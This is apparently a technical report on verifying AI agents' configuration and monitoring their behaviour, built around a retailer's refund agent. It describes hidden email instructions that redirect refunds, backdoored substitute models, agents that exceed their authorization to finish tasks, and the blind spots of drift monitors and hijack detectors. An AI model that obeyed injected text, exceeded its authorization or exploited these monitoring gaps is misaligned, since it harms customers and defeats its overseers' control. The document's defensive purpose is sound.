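The checks didn't have to find the triggers, because the extra training had also changed the models' answers to ordinary prompts. An altered model's answers matched the original's by only 0.057 on average. This is surprisingly low, about half the average match between models from different companies in Zhou's other study. The alterations may have been unusually large, or the test set-up may have reduced the match in some other way.

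Zhou's table gives detection rates for the altered models but no false-alarm rate for unaltered ones. If the original model, run twice under the same conditions, also failed a large share of the checks, a 99% detection rate would be weak evidence that the checks had detected the backdoors. The original would probably match itself well on fixed hardware, but someone needs to measure this by testing an unaltered copy. Zhou concedes that more careful training might produce substitutes that are harder to detect.

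### Comparing samples of answers

Statistical tests do not require answers to match. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) collects several answers to each prompt from two sources and tests whether both sets could have come from the same model with the same settings. One source can be a trusted copy of the weights or, for a closed model such as the retailer's, the same provider at an earlier date.

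The retailer could send 25 typical refund cases to the model when it approves the agent, collect ten answers to each, and store them. Every week it would collect 250 new answers and compute:

D = S(old, old) + S(new, new) − 2 × S(old, new)

S is the average number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt match. If nothing has changed, S is about the same between old and new answers as it is within each set, so D is near zero. If S is 12 among the old answers, 14 among the new ones and 9 between the two sets, D is 12 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 8.

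To find out whether 8 is unusually large, the software shuffles all the answers into two random groups, recomputes D, and repeats this many times. It raises an alarm if the real D exceeds 95% of the shuffled values. An unchanged model then causes a false alarm at most about 5% of the time, however variable its answers are, which is an advantage over a fixed pass mark. Weekly tests at that level would cause two or three false alarms a year. At a 1% level, the retailer could expect one every two years, but the test would also miss more real changes.

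With 250 answers from each source, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% against two common modifications, quantization (storing the weights less precisely to save money) and watermarking (marking text as machine-written). In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, the test always detected a switch to a different model, except between some members of the Llama family, where it succeeded about three times in four. It also detected light extra training more than half the time. That is lower than Zhou's 99%, but Gao and colleagues fixed the false-alarm rate in advance.

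In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints that served Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the published weights, and each audit cost less than $1. One company's version of a small Llama model gave answers about as different from the original's as those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Only two of the nine providers had disclosed changes that could affect the answers. One of these, Together AI, passed every test. Liang, who co-wrote the paper, also co-founded Together AI, and the paper states that nobody shared its results with any tested provider before publication.

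A difference doesn't necessarily mean worse answers. In the coding tests, D was only moderately related to the difference in accuracy. *Real Money, Fake Models* used the same test on three shadow APIs and found that one provider's versions of GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 differed from the official ones on mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, a pass applies only to the samples tested, so it doesn't prove that the provider is serving the official model. For the retailer, a pass also means only that the model resembles the one it sampled at approval. If the provider was already serving a substitute then, every later test would use that substitute as the reference.

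The test would probably have missed most of Claude's faults in 2025 as well. During the worst hour, about 40 of 250 answers would have come from the affected part of the service. When a fault affected 1% of requests, only two or three answers would have.

### Checking token by token

Whoever has a trusted copy of the weights can check a provider much more closely. The method that Karvonen and colleagues call Token-DiFR uses the fact that the random part of an answer isn't random to someone who knows the seed. Much current serving software picks the token with the highest value of:

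z = score + temperature × noise

The seed determines the noise, so the checker can compute the same noise as the provider. The check then has four steps:

1. The checker feeds the prompt and the provider's answer into its own copy of the model.
2. For each position, it computes z for every token, given the provider's text up to that point.
3. It subtracts the z of the provider's token from the highest z.
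4. It averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from runs it trusts.

Suppose the checker's highest score at one position is 7.31, for "approved". If the provider's answer has "accepted" there, which the checker scores at 7.30, rounding could explain the gap of 0.01. If the answer has "declined", which scores 4.10, rounding can't easily explain the gap of 3.21. The checker can process the whole answer at once, which is often three to five times faster than generating it.

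Token-DiFR distinguished a heavily quantized model from honest service almost perfectly with 300 tokens of output. It had more trouble detecting small changes when the provider and the checker used different chips. For one Qwen model, it couldn't reliably tell a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0. Because the checker knows the seed, a dishonest provider also has very little freedom to alter the output, whereas a test of samples accepts any statistically plausible text.

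Karvonen and colleagues point out that customers can already use the method on openly available models. At temperature 0 there is no noise, so the provider doesn't have to share a seed. They also describe the Rank-based Uniformity Test, which needs no seed at any temperature. For each prompt, the checker takes one answer from the provider and about 100 from its own copy of the model, then uses the copy's probabilities to rank the provider's answer among them. Over many prompts, an honest provider's answers should be spread evenly across the ranks.

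### Evidence the provider has to supply

Other methods require the provider to send something extra with each answer. In Activation-DiFR, the provider sends a compressed summary of the numbers computed inside the model, and the checker compares it with a summary from its own copy. Two tokens are enough to detect heavy quantization. But Karvonen and colleagues explain that the summary shows only that the model could have processed the text. A provider could produce the text some other way, run it through the approved model afterwards, and send a summary that matches. According to Guan, a scheme called SVIP also requires providers to expose evidence from inside the model.

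A cryptographic proof of the model's whole computation would be stronger, but proving a single step of a mid-sized model took 803 seconds in one system that Karvonen and colleagues cite.

AEX, Guan's own proposal, has a narrower aim. The customer adds an "attestation" field to the request, and the service returns its usual answer with a signature over digests of the request and the answer. If the customer requires a signature, a service that can't provide one has to report an error. When an answer arrives in pieces, a hash chain reveals whether any are missing, altered or out of order. A trusted intermediary that changes the request or the answer on the way adds a signed receipt.

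According to Guan, AEX does not prove that particular weights ran, that the provider added no hidden prompt, or that the answer is true. If the signer is dishonest, the signature proves only that this signer vouched for this answer. The signature would still be useful to the retailer because it covers the reported model name. An intermediary couldn't change the name unnoticed, and the provider couldn't later deny having reported it. Guan has tested a prototype against simulated services, but providers would have to adopt AEX before the retailer could use it.

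| Method | What the retailer compares the answer with | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Logging both names | The version in the manifest | Report the version truthfully |
| Replay check | A new answer from the declared model | Keep that version available |
| Model Equality Testing | Stored answers or a copy of the weights | Nothing extra |
| Rank-based Uniformity Test | A copy of the weights | Nothing extra |
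| Token-DiFR | A copy of the weights | Share the seed, except at temperature 0 |
| Activation-DiFR | A copy of the weights | Send internal values with each answer |
| AEX | The signer's public key | Sign each answer |

The refund agent runs on a closed model, so the retailer can use only the first three methods by itself. It could log both names for every request, compare new answers with the stored ones every week, and keep replays for disputed refunds. Token-DiFR would give much better evidence, but the provider would have to run the check itself or let an independent auditor use the weights. If the retailer moved the agent to an openly available model, it could hire an auditor to run that check without asking the provider, but it would have to review and approve the agent again.

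## Changes in behaviour that a configuration check does not see

Suppose the refund agent passes every check so far: its manifest digest is 9f2c…41e7, its credential is valid, and the provider's model responds as it did in March. The agent can still start paying refunds that it would have refused a week earlier, because its behaviour depends on what it reads as well as on its components.

### The same digest with different conduct

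The agent's own notes can change what it does. For example, a customer whose return is two months late writes, "Your colleague waived the deadline for me," and the agent records "deadline waived" in its case notes. When the customer writes again the next day, the software gives the model this note, which doesn't show that the waiver was the customer's claim. The memory rules allow notes about customers' messages, so every digest still matches.

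Hagar tested how a single remembered sentence affects which sources a model cites. Across 3,000 trials, six current models answered questions about the US midterm elections. The prompt, the tools and the search results for each question stayed the same, and only the memory varied. When the memory included a sentence saying that the user liked a particular publisher, the models cited that publisher among their first three sources 33 to 39 percentage points more often. Choosing sources is a different task from paying refunds, but the experiment shows that memory alone can change an agent's decisions.

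A wider baseline would help a little. The retailer can tighten the memory rules so that each note records who made the claim and only a clerk can enter a waiver. To catch a false note that gets through, the retailer has to watch the agent's actions, such as refunding an order that is too old to qualify.

A baseline can't include the emails that customers will send. If an email contains hidden text telling the agent that a supervisor has approved a refund to a new card, the agent may issue the refund. Otsuka and colleagues point out that such an agent's credentials remain valid and its model still matches its digest while it carries out an attacker's instructions. Zhou's log lets investigators trace where injected text entered a chain of agents, but it doesn't stop the attack. The retailer could add a policy at the enforcement point that allows refunds only to the card used to pay for the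 order. For attacks that no policy covers, it has to rely on monitoring the agent's actions.

Agents can also exceed their authorization without any attacker. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) examined 600 runs in which agents did this while using tools. AI judges classed 85.4% of the first violations as steps that advanced the task, with no competing evidence of a mistake. This is weak evidence about the agents' reasons, since the judges barely agreed when they separately labelled the causes of failure. But it suggests that an approved agent may exceed its authorization because doing so helps it finish the task.

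Changes to remote tools are harder to detect. If new code in the email service returns a false message, such as "delivery failed, customer is owed shipping costs", the agent may behave differently, and monitoring its actions could reveal this. But if the new code only keeps copies of emails, neither the agent's actions nor a replay check will reveal it. A wider baseline would help only if it included a digest or attestation of the tool's code.

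Finally, people can combine two approved agents in a way that nobody has reviewed. Suppose the retailer also has a claims agent that examines photos of broken goods and writes "damage confirmed" in the order record. The reviewers approved it because a clerk would check each claim before any payment. An engineer then lets the refund agent issue payments based on these entries. Neither agent has changed, but a doctored photo can now lead to a payment without anyone checking the claim.

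A wider baseline would help most in this case. The retailer could list in each agent's manifest which other agents may send it requests or write the records it relies on, and the new connection would then cause a mismatch. But many companies would struggle to write that list. Otsuka and colleagues cite an industry survey in which only 24.4% of organizations reported full visibility into communication between their agents.

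### A different digest with the same conduct

A configuration check can also detect a change that doesn't affect behaviour. If someone corrects "recieve" to "receive" in the refund agent's prompt, the manifest digest changes, but the agent will probably treat customers the same way.

The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Hagar tested a memory saying that the user kept a houseplant on their desk and found no detectable effect on average. The memory "The user identifies as a Republican" shifted the cited sources to the right. Changing the one word "Republican" to "Democrat" produced a much smaller shift, to the left, that was not statistically significant compared with no memory.

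The retailer can test a corrected prompt on stored refund cases before approving it. If the old and corrected prompts lead to the same decisions in 300 representative cases, the retailer can be 95% confident that decisions would differ in at most about 1% of cases. That may be enough for a spelling correction, although the sample could miss a rare input that triggers a different decision.

### Learning what is normal

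A behavioural baseline is a statistical summary of how an agent acted in past runs, not a record of what the organization approved. *AgentAssay* (2026) reduces each run to 14 numbers that describe, for example, which tools the agent used, how complex the run was and what the output looked like. Its premise is that these patterns vary little between runs even though the exact text changes every time.

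For the refund agent, a useful set of signals might look like this. The values are invented.

| Signal | Usual value | A change that might move it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools called in a case | Two to four order lookups, at most one refund | Hidden instructions to search other customers' orders |
| Order of calls | Lookup before refund in every case | A false note that makes the lookup seem unnecessary |
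| Data touched | One customer's orders | An attempt to collect addresses |
| Refund amounts | Half below $40, 5% above $150 | A change that makes the agent more generous |
| Refusals | 12% of requests | A false returns deadline |

To learn these values, the retailer would collect several weeks of logs from the approved agent, remove known incidents, and calculate how much each signal varies. It would then set limits and test them on logs from later weeks. As with stored model answers, any alteration made before the logging began would pass as normal.

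Limits also go out of date. *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) compares fixed limits with ones that adjust to recent data. Adjustable limits can account for seasonal changes, but an attacker who raises refunds by a dollar a week could also shift them. The retailer should keep the original limits and compare the adjusted ones with them. It also needs to learn the range again after changing the model. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) recalibrated its monitors this way when it moved them to another model family.

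Some harmful changes leave almost no trace in these signals. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) notes that an omission barely changes the shape of a run, because it looks like ordinary text and tool use. If the refund agent stopped considering whether customers had returned the goods, it would still look up the order, issue the refund and send an email.

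Unusual tasks can also make an unchanged agent look altered. Suppose the retailer recalls a $180 kettle, and 400 customers ask for their money back in one morning. The average refund jumps, but the agent is treating each request as it always would. If the agent had changed, it would treat the same kind of request differently. The retailer should compare cases with similar orders and complaints, and check whether the change affects every copy of the agent or only one.

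If an agent is given the same test cases each time, different tasks cannot explain a change in its behaviour. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) gives coding agents fixed problems and records how they inspect, edit and test the code, because two models may reach the same correct answer by different steps. The retailer could extend its weekly check of the model's answers to the whole agent, using a dummy payment service. These tests might reveal a changed model or email tool, but they would miss a false note in one customer's case.

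### How well detectors perform

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained several detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic agent sessions in email, banking, web, coding and medical work. In the attacked sessions, instructions planted in a tool's output had redirected the agent. The detectors scored each session's log after the session ended. Abbasi and colleagues set the alarm thresholds on the training data, so they could not tune the thresholds to the test data.

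One detector combined counts of tool calls with features such as session length and the share of calls that change something. Given one hijacked session and one normal one, it scored the hijacked one higher 87.9% of the time. However, if 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise 12.2 false alarms for every correct one. With its threshold, it caught 80% of the attacks in training. If it also caught 80% in the test, it must have flagged about 20% of normal sessions.

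The share of alarms that were real also depended on how many of the harmless sessions were hard to tell from an attack, and ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%. A kettle recall could have a similar effect on the retailer's detector.

The detectors had more trouble with new tools. When fewer than about half of the tool calls used tools the detectors had seen in training, those that had done best on familiar tools did worse than the others. Hiding some tool names during training largely fixed this. None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo, a separate set of recorded agent runs. The retailer would therefore need to train a detector on its own logs and test it again whenever it approved a new tool.

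AlignmentCheck takes a different approach, which worked better on new data. It uses a language model to check whether an agent's latest action serves a goal that the user didn't set. It needed no training on either collection, and it ranked a hijacked AgentDojo run as more suspicious than a normal one 93% of the time. But with an openly available model and AlignmentCheck's standard decision rule, fewer than one in ten alarms would be real if 2% of runs were attacks. The attackers in these tests also didn't try to evade the detectors.

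*SafetyDrift* (2026) reports a monitor that detected more than 90% of safety violations while flagging fewer than 15% of safe runs. A language model judge detected 52.6% and flagged 38.2%. These figures are for detecting safety violations, whether or not anyone has altered the agent, so they are only a rough guide to detecting drift. A refund case may also be too short to give a monitor much evidence. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, the detection rate fell from 57% in one set of runs to 38% in another at the same false-alarm budget. The difference nearly disappeared when the comparison accounted for the number of steps after each failure began.

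Staff have to investigate the false alarms. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from existing safety monitors concerned safe runs. Real and false alarms received similar scores, so raising the threshold would have discarded both. Yan and colleagues built a program that ranks alarms by how likely they are to be false, so that reviewers can clear the likeliest first. The share of false alarms may be even higher in a business where attacks are rare. In the eleven earlier evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test data.

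### One altered run in 10,000

Suppose the retailer's agents handle 10,000 cases a day, and a hostile email alters the agent's conduct in one of them. A detector catches 95% of altered runs and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. On an average day:

real alarms = 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

false alarms = 9,999 × 0.01 = 99.99

share of alarms that are real = 0.95 / 100.94 = 0.94%

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If each alarm takes ten minutes to investigate, the retailer needs about 17 hours of staff time a day to find one altered run. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0095%, or one false alarm per 10,500 normal runs. Most published detectors are much further from that target than this hypothetical one. The detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged hijacked sessions only about four times as often as normal ones, so at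 the retailer's attack rate, about one in 2,500 of its alarms would be real.

A lasting change is much easier to detect. If the email service starts returning false messages and 5% of the day's cases go wrong, the imaginary detector will raise about 570 alarms instead of 100. When cases are independent, the normal daily count varies by about 10 either way, so 570 would stand out clearly. Even if only 50 cases went wrong, the count would rise to about 147. The retailer can learn a lot from the total without knowing which alarms are real, although a kettle recall could also raise it.

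*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general method, which raises an alarm at

T = the first time t at which W(t) > b

W(t) measures how far the observations up to time t have departed from normal, and b is a limit chosen to keep false alarms rare. A lower b detects changes sooner but causes more false alarms. This method is suited to detecting a changed tool or model. A firm rule on refunds is a better defence against a single hostile email, because the money may be gone before anyone investigates the alarm.

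### Identity as agreement between declaration and observation

Otsuka and colleagues propose defining an AI agent's identity as a continuing relationship between what people declare the agent to be and what others observe it doing. A declaration layer holds the agent's claimed identity, owner and permissions. An observation layer records its tool calls and delegations. A confidence layer estimates the probability that the declarations and observations correspond, and updates it as evidence arrives.

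They give no formula for the probability and report no test of it. Bayes' rule would be one way to compute it. In the example above, the alarm lowers the probability that the run was unaltered only from 99.99% to 99.06%. A company that acted only when confidence fell below 95% would ignore the alarm, even if it concerned the one fraudulent refund of the day. The result also depends on how often agents go wrong, which the retailer doesn't know.

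Elsewhere in the survey, Otsuka and colleagues write that behaviour can't serve as an identity signal because the same prompt may lead to different actions. This seems to conflict with their definition. The two claims are consistent only if the confidence layer relies on patterns across many runs, since one action usually proves little. A single action can still prove that an agent has departed from its manifest, for example if the log shows the refund agent calling a tool that isn't one of the three listed.

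### A formal test of coherence

Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose a more exact comparison. An agent's owner registers its configuration, including a digest of the model's weights, and the system monitors attributes such as response time and how often the agent refuses a request. In the form they work through, the agent is coherent if, for every monitored attribute a:

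|observed(a) − baseline(a)| ≤ tolerance(a)

In the paper's example, an agent that trades on a financial platform usually responds in 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15. The tolerance is three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds. The platform observes a response time of 280 milliseconds, and the agent fails because the difference of 80 exceeds the tolerance. Earlier, the paper treats 220 milliseconds as a sign of incoherence in an agent that claims to respond within 200. That agent would pass with a 45-millisecond tolerance, so the result depends heavily on the chosen limit.

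The test detects any replacement of the model that moves at least one monitored attribute beyond its tolerance. This theorem follows almost directly from how the test works. The test therefore relies on the assumption that a replacement will move an attribute that far, which Ramil and colleagues argue people can check in practice. They concede that the test misses any replacement that stays within every tolerance. They report no experiment, so nobody knows how many real replacements the test would catch.

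The registered digest also contributes nothing to the comparison, because a digest of the weights doesn't predict a response time. The expected value has to come from a declared target or from past runs. The test is therefore a behavioural baseline attached to a registered identity, and a slow network could cause the same failure as a new model. Under the general definition, an agent is incoherent if any policy comparing its configuration with its conduct returns "false". Read literally, that makes every agent incoherent, because someone could write a policy that always returns "false". An implementer therefore has to set the list of policies in advance.

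Monitoring more attributes makes evasion harder but adds false alarms. Suppose the retailer checked eight independent attributes once a day, each following a normal distribution, with tolerances of three standard deviations. It would have a false alarm on about 2% of days, or about eight days a year, which is manageable. Response time would be a poor attribute to monitor for the refund agent, because a false note could make it pay the wrong customer just as quickly. The retailer would do better to monitor refund amounts, refusals and the age of refunded orders.

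### Reading a digest and a behavioural alarm together

The two kinds of evidence are more useful in combination, because each narrows down what the other could mean:

| Manifest digest | Conduct | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Matches | Usual | The approved agent is working normally, or a change is too rare or too small to notice |
| Matches | Unusual | An unusual task, a false note, a hostile email, a changed remote tool or a new connection to another agent |
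| Differs | Usual | A harmless edit, an unrecorded update, or a change that has not yet affected a case |
| Differs | Unusual | A change to the agent that may already be affecting customers |

If refunds suddenly rise while the digest matches, the retailer can check the emails, notes and outside services first instead of searching the prompt for an edit. If the digest differs, the retailer still has to read the change, even when the agent seems to behave normally. Someone may have added a prompt instruction to approve every refund for one named customer, and the agent's conduct would look normal until that customer writes in.

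## Handling a mismatch and testing the checks

At 11:00 on a Wednesday, the retailer's monitor reports that the refund policy no longer matches its digest in the manifest. The approved refund cap is $200, but the enforcement point is applying a cap of $2,000. The other nine components match. Nobody knows yet whether someone typed an extra zero, forgot to record an approved change, or broke in.

### The order of work after an alarm

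The retailer can follow the same steps whatever the cause turns out to be:

1. Preserve the running state. Save the prompt, tool list and policy as loaded, along with the logs and case notes, and stop the software from deleting notes when cases close.
2. Limit what the agent can do.
3. Use the component digests to find what changed, and compare it with the approved copy.
4. Look for a change request that matches the new content.
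5. Restore the approved version, approve the new one, or investigate.

The retailer should preserve the agent's state first, because many people's instinct is to restart the agent, which erases whatever it holds in memory. But refunds continue while someone copies files, so the retailer should limit the agent's access at almost the same time. It can avoid disturbing the evidence by blocking refunds at the enforcement point instead of changing the agent. In Oswal and Cadeddu's system, the enforcement point checks a kill switch at every request, so a stopped agent loses access at its next action rather than when its credential expires.

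For the fourth step, AWS recommends regularly comparing snapshots of each environment and raising an alert for any difference that no approved change explains. A request explains a difference only if it matches the content of the change as well as its date. If finance asked on Tuesday for a cap of $150, that request doesn't explain a cap of $2,000 on Wednesday. Including the new component's digest in each request would make the match quick to check.

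Software could also restore the approved version automatically. AWS recommends automatic remediation, and NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, has an optional control for it. According to *SI-7 Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity*, an organization that adopts this control chooses whether its system shuts down, restarts or applies another safeguard, such as reversing the change. Automatic restoration is fast, but it can destroy evidence or undo an urgent fix that someone approved but forgot to record. An intruder who still has access can also repeat the change. The retailer could automatically block the refund agent's refunds and leave the restoration to a person.

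### Tracing the refunds made under the $2,000 cap

Staff block all refunds at 11:04. Approval record No. 112 allows a new policy only if it lowers the cap, and a search finds no other approval and no change request. The policy system's log shows that an engineer's account raised the cap at 10:17.

In this example, which uses invented figures, the retailer now has to find everything the agent did since the last good check. The monitor compares the policy every hour and found no difference at 10:00, so the period runs from 10:00 to 11:04. At 40 actions a minute, that is 2,560 actions in about 256 cases. Staff should search the log by the agent's name, because a search for the approved manifest digest could miss the entries they need.

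| Refunds between 10:00 and 11:04 | Number | Total | What staff do |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 or less | 187 | $9,350 | Review a sample, since the approved cap allowed these amounts |
| More than $200 | 3 | $5,760 | Ask the payment provider to stop them |
| On the provider's statement but missing from the log | 0 | $0 | Look for a route around the enforcement point |

Starting at 10:17 would be a mistake, because whoever used the engineer's account might also have altered the policy system's log. Even the 10:00 check is useful only if the monitor was working. If staff doubt that it was, they should start from the last time the monitor caught a change planted to test it.

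The three large refunds need a separate explanation, because the agent's prompt still states a cap of $200 and the agent should have sent these cases to a clerk. Something it read, perhaps a customer's email, may have led it to issue the refunds instead. In Erik P's proposal for Accountability-Gated Deployment, the receipt for each action includes digests of the inputs that influenced it, which investigators could match against stored emails. Signed receipts for refused requests could also help. For example, if the enforcement point had refused five refunds of about $1,900 on Tuesday, somebody may have been blocked by the cap and then set about raising it.

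Erik P also notes that methods for reversing an action are well developed for financial transactions, rare for emails and nonexistent for physical movement. The payment provider may be able to stop the three refunds, but the retailer can't take back the emails announcing them.

The retailer's next step depends on the engineer's answer. If the change was a typing mistake, the retailer restores the policy and recovers the money. If finance wanted the higher cap, the head of support can approve it now, but the new record should carry the current time so that the log still shows 47 minutes without approval. If the engineer knows nothing about the change, the retailer should treat the account as stolen, revoke its credentials and check every other agent whose settings it could edit.

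Staff should restore the policy from the archived copy after checking it against the manifest, since a recent backup may already contain the change. They also need to read the case notes written since 10:00, because restoring the policy would not remove a false note such as "refunds up to $2,000 allowed". Once a new measurement matches the manifest, staff can unblock refunds.

### When a check cannot run

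On another day the monitor might crash or the network might fail, leaving the enforcement point with no result. The retailer has three options. It can refuse every action, let the agent continue with reduced powers, or rely on the last successful check for a limited time. Erik P chooses between them by kind of action:

| Kind of action | Rule when the check cannot run | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Payments, identity changes and anything irreversible | Refuse | Issuing a refund |
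| Control of machinery | Disable powerful movement but keep monitoring | Stopping a warehouse robot's arm while its cameras stay on |
| Minor, reversible actions | Rely on a recent result until it expires, then check again | Changing a label on an order |

The rules for machinery differ because cutting all power could be dangerous. Some actions don't fit the table well. An email to a customer is usually minor, but nobody can unsend it, so the retailer has to decide which rule applies. It could let the agent draft replies during an outage and send them afterwards.

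If the retailer relies on an earlier result for up to ten minutes, an attacker who changes the agent and then disables the monitor can have the agent take up to 400 actions before the result expires. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies in four other countries, describes a similar case in which an attacker takes over a scheduling component used by a customer support agent. The agent keeps relying on old permission decisions, and the attacker reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. The retailer should therefore never use an earlier result for payments, and should never let one override a mismatch.

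Reducing the agent's powers means that people have to do the rest of its work. The refund agent makes about 180 refunds an hour. If a clerk needs three minutes for each, the retailer needs nine clerks on hand for as long as the outage lasts. Otherwise customers wait, much as they would if the enforcement point refused everything.

Oswal and Cadeddu accept that a reliable control will refuse requests during a fault, since one that stopped enforcing then would protect the company only when nothing is wrong. They point out that the enforcement point must therefore be at least as dependable as the most critical agent that relies on it. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, which would delay roughly 1,600 of the refund agent's refunds.

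The checks also delay every action, which must wait for a network round trip, a policy decision and a write to storage. If the system must also sign each log entry before replying, requests wait their turn to be added to the hash chain. Signing after the reply shortens the wait, but someone could alter the entry undetected before the system signs it. Oswal and Cadeddu regard this as a decision about security as well as speed. Each agent also needs its own helper program for credentials. Connecting an agent takes several times as much code as running it without controls, although a company can reuse most of that code for the next agent.

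They advise against using their own design when an agent has a small, fixed set of actions, works inside one company and never has to convince an outsider. In that case, checks inside the agent's own program are simpler and faster. The refund agent has only three tools, but it moves money and its payment provider wants evidence, so the added complexity and delay are easier to justify.

### Planting changes

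Oswal and Cadeddu found three similar faults in their system. The verifier showed a ready status for fifty days while checking nothing, no program was evaluating the alerts in their catalogue, and a readiness check could never fail because of how they had written it. They now distinguish between a component they have built and one they have connected.

The retailer can avoid relying on the absence of errors by giving its checks something to find:

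| Test | Correct result | Fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Make a harmless change to each component in turn | An alarm that names the component | A component that nobody measures |
| Resend a clerk's approval of last week's $350 refund | A refusal | Approvals that work more than once |
| Disconnect the monitor | An alarm about the missing result, then the outage rule | A monitor that can stop unnoticed |
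| Reinstall an approved version that the retailer has withdrawn | A refusal | A checker that accepts any signed version |
| Change nothing | No alarm | False alarms |

A harmless change might be a blank line in the prompt, an unused file in the container image or a refund cap one cent lower. Erik P's list of tests adds a token stolen from another agent, a request for a tool outside the manifest, an attempt to gain wider powers and a hostile instruction hidden in a document. The enforcement point should refuse all of these.

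Some tests have to use the live agent, because planting changes in a test copy shows that the checking software works but not that it is connected to the agents that issue refunds. To limit the risk, the retailer can change one of its five live copies at a time and hold that copy's refunds until the test ends.

Staff should count detections separately for each component, because a monitor that catches nine out of ten changes scores 90% overall but could still miss every change to the refund policy. Testing all ten components on all five copies takes 50 tests and is more useful than repeating the same edit twenty times. Staff should also record how long each alarm took and whether anyone acted on it.

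The people who respond to alarms shouldn't know when a test is coming, but they might then dismiss a real attack as a test. To prevent this, one manager can keep a sealed list of the planted digests, and staff can treat every alarm as real until the manager confirms that its digest is on the list.

Between tests, the retailer could run a dummy agent with no access to money and a prompt that is always wrong. The monitor should report a mismatch for it at every check. If those reports stop, the monitor has stopped working, and staff will know within an hour instead of after fifty days.

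### Approved versions that have been withdrawn

A simple checker is most likely to fail the test in which an old version is reinstalled. Suppose the retailer approved an earlier prompt in January and withdrew it in February, after customers found that it let them claim a refund twice. Approval record No. 98 covers that version, has a valid signature and doesn't expire until December. If an intruder reinstalls the January version, the files will match a manifest that the head of support signed.

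The enforcement point therefore has to check that the approval is current as well as genuine. It could store the digest of the one manifest each agent may use, or a minimum version number that only increases. Either record needs the same protection as the manifest, because an intruder who could lower the minimum could bring back the January prompt.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping earlier versions so that a company can return an agent to "known-good" behaviour. But an engineer under pressure might restore a withdrawn version because it ran for weeks without an alarm. The archive should label each withdrawn version with the reason for its withdrawal, and a restored version should pass the same approval check as a new one.

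### Agents that nobody registered

These tests cover only the agents the retailer knows about. An employee with a model provider's access key and a script can create another agent in an afternoon, and the retailer will have no manifest to compare it with. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo write that people commonly share their own login details with agents, and that agents on local machines make a central register hard to maintain.

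Oswal and Cadeddu suggest comparing several sources of evidence and examining where the sources disagree. The retailer could compare its code, deployment records, issued credentials and network traffic. The agents below are invented.

| Agent | Code | Deployment | Credential | Traffic | What the retailer should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund-agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Check that the details match the register |
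| returns-helper | Yes | No | No | No | Nothing yet, since nobody has deployed it |
| old test copy | Yes | No | Yes | No | Revoke the unused credential |
| promo-bot | No | No | Yes | Yes | Block it and find out who is using the credential |
| invoice-reader | No | No | No | Yes | Trace the traffic, which may come from an employee's laptop |

A credential in use without matching code or a matching deployment is a serious warning, because a thief may be using it. Larry Kovalsky of the security company Netskope describes how attackers stole tokens from Drift, an AI sales agent, in August 2025 and used them to take data from more than 700 organizations. They didn't have to alter the agent, so comparing Drift with its manifest would not have revealed the theft, although traffic from an unexpected place might have.

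Oswal and Cadeddu have written a program that searches code for agents, but their running system doesn't use it yet. Their enforcement point records attempts at actions it has no definition for, which can reveal a new use of a known agent. It keeps one row per type of action rather than per attempt, because a refused agent may retry often enough to fill the table. This record can't reveal an agent that never contacts the enforcement point.

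The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regularly comparing running agents with a register and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't in it. Few organizations may be ready to do this. In a May 2026 survey of 275 US federal technology and security leaders, only 24% reported high or complete visibility into AI systems' use of programming interfaces, according to Kovalsky. Netskope sponsored the survey and had an interest in the result.

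### What official guidance and law ask for

No official text discussed here requires a company like the retailer to prove what configuration its agent is running. The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners comes closest. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced it on 1 May. The co-authors include the US National Security Agency and agencies from Canada, New Zealand and the UK. They recommend that agents use cryptographic attestation to prove they are running "expected and unmodified code". They also recommend checking the integrity of task definitions and, before an agent acts, comparing its current objectives with an approved baseline.

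The guidance presents its measures as recommended practices, although Kovalsky calls knowing what an agent can reach "a named federal security requirement". The guidance also leaves important details open, such as who checks the attestation and whether "code" includes the prompt. The retailer may find it harder to follow the agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, since an agent that pays out money may not qualify.

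US federal agencies have firmer duties under SP 800-53, although NIST wrote its controls for information systems in general. Control CM-2 requires a documented baseline configuration for systems at every impact level, and an update whenever someone installs or upgrades a component (CSF Tools' *CM*, a copy of the catalogue). For moderate- and high-impact systems, CM-3 requires the organization to decide which changes to control, review and approve them, and keep records (CSF Tools' *CM-3*). NIST's explanation, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3*, extends this to unscheduled and unauthorized changes. CM-14 blocks the installation of chosen components unless they have an approved digital signature. FedRAMP's *Configuration Management* lets cloud companies use digests where signatures aren't available.

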